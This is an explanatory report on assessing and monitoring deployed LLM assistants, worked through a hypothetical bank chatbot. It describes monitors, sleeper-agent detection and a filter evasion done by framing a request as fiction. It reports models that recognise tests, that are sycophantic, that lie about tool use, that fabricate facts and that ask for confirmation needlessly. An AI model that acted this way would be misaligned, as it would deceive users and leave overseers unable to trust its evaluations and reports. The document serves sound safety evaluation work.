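# Continuous Monitoring of LLM Traffic for Semantic Anomalies and One-Time AI Risk Assessment

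## What one-time assessment and continuous monitoring are

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, from patterns in a very large body of earlier text, what should come next. Organisations build LLMs into customer-service assistants, search tools and agents that act on a user's behalf, and they can look for the dangers of doing so at two different times. A one-time assessment judges the system's risks at one date, on one version, from tests and analysis. Continuous monitoring examines the traffic, meaning the prompts, responses and tool calls that pass through the system once people are using it. (A tool call is an instruction from the model to another piece of software, for example to look up a balance.)

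A hypothetical bank runs an assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a day. It answers questions about cards, fees and mortgages, and it can freeze a lost card. The bank's risk team tested it before launch, wrote up the results and approved it. If 1 conversation in 10,000 still contains a serious failure, such as revealing another customer's account details or inventing a right to a refund, there are 20 serious failures a day. The manager responsible for the assistant does not know this figure. She must decide whether to rely on the risk team's report or also pay to monitor the traffic.

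*Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026) announced that three US banking agencies had revised their joint guidance on model risk in April 2026. The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the sentence that excludes it.

### What an assessment contains

The risk team's document starts with the intended use: who will talk to the assistant, about what, and what it may do for them. A threat analysis then lists what could go wrong, both when customers use the assistant as the bank intends and when someone tries to abuse it. Staff or automated scripts then test the assistant by sending it prompts and grading its responses. The document ends with a judgement of the risk that remains after the bank has fixed what it can, and a named person accepts or refuses that risk.

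Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act follows much the same pattern, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may well exclude a customer-service assistant. The article, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 9 — Risk Management System*, calls for an analysis of known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and an estimate of those that may emerge in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. Its testing paragraphs, which DATUREX reprints, require tests before the system goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. If a bank decides how many leaked account details it will tolerate in 5,000 test conversations before it runs them, it can fail the test, whereas it could call any result acceptable if it set the limit afterwards.

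The same article describes all this as a continuous process throughout the system's life, so a one-time assessment is a single pass through a cycle that providers are legally expected to repeat. Its result holds for one combination of model, standing instructions and tools, and it comes mostly from controlled tests, which cannot reproduce everything real customers do.

### What a monitor does

A monitor is a program that scores traffic during or after use and raises an alert when a score crosses a threshold. At the bank, it would record and score each conversation and alert a member of staff to review any that crossed the threshold. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources and divides the work into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Descriptions of the software tend to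 leave out the first and last stages, in which people define normal behaviour and choose the threshold before the monitor can run, and change the system after an alert proves real. The paper also finds that detection and alerting mostly run automatically, while setting up monitors and investigating faults still take a good deal of human work. The bank would therefore learn what an alert means only once a reviewer had examined the conversation.

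*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends logging which documents the system retrieved, what it passed to its tools, what the user approved, which model version answered and the output of any safety detector. If the assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee, a reviewer with only the transcript cannot tell whether the model misread the current price list or correctly read an old one, and these faults need different repairs.

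*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators should expect failures as a normal part of running these systems, which is a reason to monitor even a competently assessed one. The paper notes that security teams continuously monitor conventional software because no system of any size is free of defects, and argues that the unpredictability of LLMs makes the case for monitoring stronger. It is a position paper and doesn't measure how well monitoring works. Its argument does fit the bank, where 20 failures in 200,000 conversations could occur even with a careful risk team.

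### Semantic anomalies and operational signals

A semantic anomaly is a message, or a pattern across many messages, whose meaning is unusual for the system. Three examples from the bank show how varied these anomalies can be.

- One customer asks how to split cash deposits so that the bank will not report them. Nobody else has asked anything like it all month.
- Over six weeks, questions about closing an account rise from 1 conversation in 50 to 1 in 10. Every single message is ordinary.
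- A customer asks about savings rates, and the assistant recommends a particular cryptocurrency in polished, friendly prose. The reply would pass unnoticed on an investment forum, but it is out of character for a bank.

These match types of anomaly that *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes for all kinds of data. The deposit question is a point anomaly, a single item that is unusual on its own. The rise in account closures is a group anomaly, a set of items that are unusual only when taken together. The investment tip is a contextual anomaly, an item that is unusual only in certain contexts. For example, a mean daily temperature below freezing is normal in the Antarctic but very odd in the Amazon rainforest.

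The underlying definition comes from Ruff and colleagues, who treat normal behaviour as a probability distribution with density p⁺(x) and call an item x an anomaly when p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold. Raising τ makes the monitor flag more items. Nobody at the bank knows p⁺, so the monitor can only estimate it from a baseline, which is a sample of past traffic, or statistics drawn from it, that defines normal behaviour.

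An item can have a low probability for different reasons. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a collection of cat pictures, in which a dog comes from a different process, a LaPerm is a rare breed of cat, and a newly bred cat means that the collection itself is changing. The bank will see all three kinds: a fraudster's prompt, a genuine question about an aunt's safe-deposit key, and a run of questions about a savings account it launched on Monday. Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that the detection methods are essentially the same for each, so a high anomaly score shows only that a message is unusual, not whether it is harmful. These methods may also miss a serious failure expressed in familiar words.

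Most organisations already monitor operational signals such as response time, error counts and cost, but these give little information about what messages mean. Naveed and colleagues describe "silent failures", in which a system stays available and returns technically valid responses while their relevance or safety gets worse. For example, the reply about cryptocurrency may arrive in a second with no error code. Operational signals are still useful because some faults show up there first. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* lists tool loops, floods of prompts and "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the operator's bill. In each case, the individual messages may seem harmless.

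Searching for forbidden words lies somewhere between the two. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) distinguishes syntactic monitoring, which filters outputs for forbidden words or patterns, from semantic monitoring, which enforces constraints specific to the system's domain, such as the bank's ban on investment advice. A word filter that blocks "cryptocurrency" still lets "digital coins" through. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to get past a lock and can avoid the blocked terms by asking for a scene in a novel where somebody enters a restricted room without the key.

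### Turning meaning into numbers

To score meaning, a program must be able to compare texts that share few words. A second language model can grade each conversation, or a small, separate model can convert each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses an embedding model that turns each text into 384 numbers in about 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. At that speed, processing one response from each of the bank's daily conversations would take about 27 minutes.

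The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which two lists point. For lists a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The value runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the same direction. Suppose, for the sake of a small example, that embeddings had only three numbers:

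| Message | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "Someone stole my card" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| "I have lost my debit card" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| "Write me a poem about pirates" | (0, 0.28, 0.96) |

Each of these lists has length 1, so the division doesn't change the result. The two card messages score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. The first card message and the pirate poem score 0 + 0.6 × 0.28 + 0 ≈ 0.17. If a monitor's baseline came mostly from card questions, the poem would be far from it.

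The sleeper-agent work, which looks for models with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, applies the idea to responses. It averages the embeddings of known safe responses into one central point, measures each new response's distance from that point (1 minus the cosine similarity), and flags the response if its distance is unusually large compared with those of the safe responses. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a check closer to the cryptocurrency example. It compares each live response with a reference response that fits the chatbot's intended persona. When the distance exceeds a threshold, the system escalates the response instead of blocking it outright, since legitimate answers vary too. This limited trust in the score seems right, because two replies that quote fees of £5 and £15 will usually have nearly identical embeddings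 even though only one of them can be correct.

### Four rates

The bank needs to know how well the alerts match the real failures, whatever method produces the score. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real problems that a monitor flags. A monitor that flags 18 of the day's 20 serious failures has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The bank has 199,980 harmless conversations a day, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alerts. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is a real problem, here 0.01 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are real problems. If a reviewer opens 50 alerts and finds 2 real failures, precision is 4 per cent.

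A supplier's claim that a product "catches 90 per cent" of failures describes its recall, which is easily confused with precision. The claim doesn't establish how many harmless conversations reviewers must read to find those failures, which depends on the false-positive rate and prevalence. Precision is also easier to measure than recall. The bank can calculate precision from the alerts its staff have reviewed, but to measure recall, staff must also check conversations that raised no alert for failures the monitor missed.

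### The official survey of the field

The fullest official account of monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and on a review that began with 23 papers and grew to 87. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 members of a NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the survey gives a total of over 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

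Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", of an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, once the system is at least partly in operation. A yearly field study would count, and so would repeating the pre-launch tests every month. A program that scores traffic is only one kind of monitoring, and the survey's six categories include other things an organisation might want to measure. The bank examples here are invented.

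| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | What it might concern at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Answers about fees become vaguer after a model update |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response time doubles on Monday mornings |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | The assistant agrees with customers who are mistaken |
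| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A user tries to talk the assistant into opening another account |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | The assistant recommends an investment |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Customers in debt borrow more after using the assistant |

Semantic monitoring is most directly useful for functionality and security, because changes in the assistant's answers and attempts to manipulate it both appear in the text of the traffic. It can also provide evidence on human factors and compliance, where the failure is often in what the assistant wrote. The older signals work better for operational monitoring. Semantic monitoring can provide little evidence about large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for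 analysing conversations, that chat data does not directly show the full effects of AI on society.

The survey's main finding is that people agree monitoring is needed but don't yet have mature methods for it. Rao and colleagues call best practices, validated methods and even common terminology "nascent". Workshop participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor, how to monitor it, and what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. This evidence comes from notes of unrecorded meetings and from papers that the team found largely by following citations. It shows what practitioners feel they lack but doesn't measure how any method performs. The review by Naveed and colleagues comes closer to measuring performance. Of the 78 sources in it that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluate monitoring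 in live production. Most of the 45 are the websites of monitoring tools. A bank that buys such a tool should expect to measure the tool's true-positive and false-positive rates on the bank's own traffic.

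## What a one-time assessment can and cannot establish

A customer has usually read leaked account details by the time a monitor raises an alert about them. Some monitors hold a reply back while they score it, but they can stop only the problems they detect. The bank's risk team works before launch with invented customers and accounts, so it can provoke the same leak without harming anyone. The more severe a failure is, the more important it is to find it before launch.

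Testers can also try things that customers hardly ever do. Of the 200,000 people who talk to the assistant on a given day, perhaps none will try to make it freeze a stranger's card until somebody finds a way to profit from it, but a tester can spend a week trying. The companies that build the underlying models have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes checks on whether its most advanced models could do severe harm through cyberattacks or help to create biological weapons. Developers can learn little about either ability from ordinary conversations, and they want to know whether a model has it before somebody tries to use it.

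An assessment also happens while the bank can still decide not to release the assistant. Cancelling a launch is cheaper than withdrawing a service that customers have come to rely on. But a bad result will stop the launch only if somebody has agreed beforehand that it should. In early 2025, OpenAI let some of its safety tests block a release, but used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) mostly to track progress.

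If the assistant leaks even one account number in testing, that proves it can leak, but a test with no leaks is much weaker evidence that it can't. A short calculation shows how much weaker.

### The rule of three

Suppose the risk team runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no serious failure. Let p be the chance that any one conversation fails. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is

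(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons, who may be tempted to assume that an operation with no complications so far has no risk. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30.

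For the bank, 3/3,000 is 0.1 per cent, or 200 serious failures a day. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above 0.1 per cent, more than 95 per cent of such tests would find at least one failure. Lower rates remain quite possible, including the bank's actual rate of 1 in 10,000, or 20 failures a day. At that rate, the chance of a test finding no failures is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent, so the manager would most likely receive a clean report.

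| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound | Chance of a clean test if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 5% |

A larger test can establish more, but it is harder to pass and requires more grading. If the bank will tolerate 20 failures a day, it needs 30,000 conversations without a failure to show that the assistant meets the limit. An assistant that only just meets the limit will fail that test 95 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, its true failure rate must be at most about 1 in 285,000 conversations, which is less than one failure a day. Live traffic supplies 30,000 conversations in under four hours, but a person or an automated system still has to grade them.

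The bound also depends on how the team builds and grades its tests. If the 3,000 conversations are 100 scenarios with 30 wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect the result, the team has effectively run 100 tests and the bound is 3 per cent. If the grader catches only 80 per cent of failures, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent, or 250 failures a day. The bound applies to customers' conversations only if the test conversations resemble them.

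### One prompt, many answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A test that records one answer per prompt will miss most rare harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. They first collected one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 to each with the usual randomness. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully in the first test and gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them in the second. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

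Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of this rise. If it wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, then 10,000 answers to each request would produce at least one false finding for about 63 per cent of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

Nobody can afford 10,000 answers to every prompt, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They altered the model's internal activity to create a deliberately unsafe version q, drew k answers from it, and corrected for the alteration:

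estimated risk = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model produces answer xᵢ, q(xᵢ) is the same probability for the unsafe version, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer therefore counts as 1/1,000. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which a bank that rents its model from a provider usually doesn't have.

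The same work found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to draw out harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but for the riskiest rewording it was 28 per cent. If the bank's testers ask a question in only one way, they learn little about how the assistant responds to customers' own wording.

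Repeating each prompt a few times only partly shows how the risk of failure varies between prompts. Two assistants could each fail 1 per cent of single-answer tests, even if one has a 1 per cent chance of failing on every prompt and the other always fails on 1 prompt in 100 and never on the rest. If customers try every prompt 100 times, the first will fail at least once on 63 per cent of prompts and the second still on only 1 per cent. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, with n answers per prompt, the counts of failures determine only n summary figures (moments) of how risk varies between prompts, and adding more prompts doesn't supply the rest. Any forecast for more than n attempts therefore has to rely on an assumption about the missing figures.

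### Forecasting failures too rare to test

A prompt that produced a refusal may still have come close to producing a worse response, and testers can use such near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposes a way to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from a small test with no failures.

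They start with each test prompt's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), that rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Then they take the ten highest scores and compare each with S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that in the tail these points should lie close to a straight line:

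log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Since one prompt in n has a score above the level where S = 1/n, extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. From 1,000 test prompts, the bank could estimate how close the riskiest of a day's 200,000 conversations would come to a serious failure.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the actual results. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72 per cent of the time, and were too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 per cent of the time. Most of these tests measured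 the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that is quick to compute. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, but a warning with that margin is still worth having if the assessment would otherwise report no problem.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Angell and colleagues, using their own estimates of harm, found that forecasts of this general type worked well on unseen requests. However, they split 7,725 reworded requests at random into a test group and a deployment group, so the deployment group probably contained many rewordings of requests in the test group.

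The method of Jones and colleagues did worse in a harder trial. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

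Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to the shape of the tail, which need not be a straight line, and partly to rare types of prompt missing from the test set. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 at the bank comes from somebody settling a dead relative's affairs, and the assistant handles these badly. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 74 per cent chance of containing none. The forecaster then fits its line to the scores of ordinary conversations, which contain no evidence of these failures. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until its failures become easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts this cut the squared error by a factor of about 3, but they trained only models of modest size, and a bank that rents its model would have to ask the provider to retrain it.

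### Prompts that nobody wrote

Testers write prompts for the failures they can think of. They also tend to choose difficult prompts, because easy ones rarely reveal anything. Both habits are sensible for finding faults, but they make the results a poor guide to how often customers will encounter those faults.

OpenAI tests new models on real prompts that made its earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares the results with real traffic. On the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers 7.7 per cent of the time and its successor GPT-5.4 gave none. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rate of the same failure fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies, so the test result was a poor forecast of how much the failure would decline in real use.

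### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call such detection "evaluation awareness," and Rao and colleagues cite it as one reason to keep measuring systems after release.

Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real conversations. First, they gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or a real conversation. It classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, and misclassed 5.38 per cent of real conversations as tests. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it misjudged came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

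A reader looking for signs of a test may notice things that a model busy with a task does not, so the other two measures looked at the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. In tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour such as scheming or cheating, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. It reasoned about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it in 62 to 76 per cent of those test samples and in 0.12 per cent of real conversations.

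These figures don't show how much awareness changes the measured failure rate, but they give the bank a reason to distrust a test set in which every customer is called Test User, writes in full sentences and has the account number 12345678.

### A release that passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

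OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. It ran its standard sets of test prompts, with generally good results, and safety tests that concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. OpenAI also gave it to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, and they appeared to like it.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The rule of three therefore gave no bound on the rate of this failure, because n, the number of relevant trials, was zero however many prompts OpenAI ran. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

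The A/B test shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI's longer account explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in it. The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer one adds that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

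OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a launch, and announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one.

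Both accounts come from the company that made the mistake, and neither gives the rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update. They are still good evidence that a well-funded developer with four kinds of checks can miss a fault that its users notice in a weekend. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but they won't help detect a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

### Replaying real conversations

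OpenAI later responded to these problems by testing with prompts from real users. Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation, and it has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for types of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
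4. Count how often each known type occurs, and use that rate as the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real traffic and compare.

The prompts are representative because they come from actual use, and they contain few signs that the model is being tested. The simulated conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures of evaluation awareness.

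The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, spanning August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their final forecasts after its release but before they looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

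Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 per cent), compared with 7 (54 per cent) for the difficult prompts, though this is a small sample. Across all the tracked categories with changes of that size, deployment simulation was right 84 per cent of the time.

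The forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and simply repeating each category's old rate would probably also give a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with assuming that rates would not change, and the two did about equally well. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence of an improvement). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The table gives some of the best and worst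 results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

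The forecast caught a threefold rise in lying about tools, which an assumption of no change would have missed. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become less than half as common, but they became more common. The worst error was a 21-fold underestimate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Assuming no change in that rate would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

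Deployment simulation gave better estimates than difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected two errors in the comparison figures after seeing the results. Both corrections made their own method look worse, and they published the scores from before and after the corrections.

Most of the largest errors seem to have come from the mechanics of the replay. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real conversations, and the misbehaviour rates still differed from those in live use. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Tools are particularly hard to replay. If the bank replays a conversation about a lost card, the new model must be able to call the card-freezing tool and receive a believable response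 without freezing a real card. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool responses, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

The automated graders are another weakness because they may systematically overlook a type of failure, and the comparison in the fifth step cannot reveal this. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, so the overlooked failures would be missing from both the forecast and the actual rate, and the two would agree.

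The method's usefulness to the bank depends on the conversations the bank has, and before its first launch it has none. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 per cent of the time. Public chats contain little about overdraft fees, so the bank might do better with old transcripts from its human advisers. Once the assistant is running, the bank can use its traffic to renew the assessment. The study also left out OpenAI's business customers and everyone who reaches its models through other companies' software, so its accuracy figures do not come from traffic like the bank's.

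Scale is less of an obstacle with replayed traffic than it was with hand-written tests. If the new version failed as often as the old, a replay of one full day at the bank would contain about 20 serious failures, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

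Even an accurate rate can go out of date. The researchers followed each category week by week and found that, in the median category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than it changed from one model to the next. In the quarter of categories with the largest movements, the biggest jumps tended to come with a new model. OpenAI also adjusted its standing instructions during these periods, and the data cannot separate the effects of those adjustments from the effects of changes in what users asked. Either way, the risk team could measure the assistant's failure rate correctly in March and find a different one in May, with the same model still in place.

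## Detecting model changes after the assessment

The bank's risk team approved one combination of model, standing instructions and tools. Any part can change afterwards while the assistant keeps its name, and sometimes someone outside the bank makes the change without the bank knowing. The table lists the main parts, with invented examples.

| What changes | Example at the bank | Who makes the change |
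|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The provider trains the model further to resist a new form of abuse | Provider |
| Compression | The provider stores the weights less precisely to save money | Provider |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | A manager adds "keep answers short" | Bank or provider |
| Retrieval data | Somebody uploads next year's fee list in November | Bank |
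| Tools | The card-freezing tool starts to accept a surname in place of a card number | Bank |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks questions about inherited accounts | Bank or provider |
| Serving software | The provider moves the model to different chips | Provider |

The bank can log its own changes but not a silent update, which is a change the provider does not announce. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) count unannounced changes to a safety filter, or to the rules that route requests between models, as silent updates even if the weights stay the same. They point out that current AI rules mostly apply to the model itself, while many changes happen in the software around it.

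Much of the concern about changing models goes back to Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), whose results Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) summarise in *You've Changed*. Chen et al. compared two releases each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart, and found that performance had improved on some tasks and worsened on others. The releases were openly different versions, so the results show how much an update can change performance, but not that OpenAI hid an update.

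### What providers disclose

Customers' software requests a model by name. The name may be an alias, which points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, or a snapshot name, which should always refer to one fixed version. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months and served ten documented releases under it. A bank that had assessed the first release and left the alias in its code would have ended up using a model it had never tested.

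Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and APIs of nine model providers. All nine offered versioned model names, and seven published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had evaluated, though some of its figures came from other internal versions. None gave outsiders a way to match an API response to the evaluation of the model version that produced it. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A customer cannot tell from these names whether the published results apply to the model it is using.

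One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so there was no independent second score. The study covers only public information, and a bank with a large contract might get more privately. The gap is technically avoidable, though. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployed version with a hash, a code computed from its contents, and lets customers keep requesting that version.

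### Faults that routine tests missed

A model can also get worse when nobody meant to update it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this problem from deliberate substitution, because the provider believes it is still serving the same model.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the systems that run its Claude models. In one, which began on 5 August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for very long inputs and got worse responses. The fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load-balancing change that sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor responses repeatedly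 while others noticed nothing.

From late August, a misconfiguration occasionally made the models choose very improbable tokens (words or parts of words), so a question in English might get an answer with Thai characters in the middle. New code for choosing tokens also exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chips. This fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

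Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations and testing changes on small groups first. These checks missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation until late in the month, when Anthropic opened an investigation. Its privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

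The frequency of the routing fault also varied with where a customer bought access. On Amazon Bedrock, which offers Claude to Amazon's cloud customers, it peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A test on one service would have been a poor guide to the other, even though both sold the same model.

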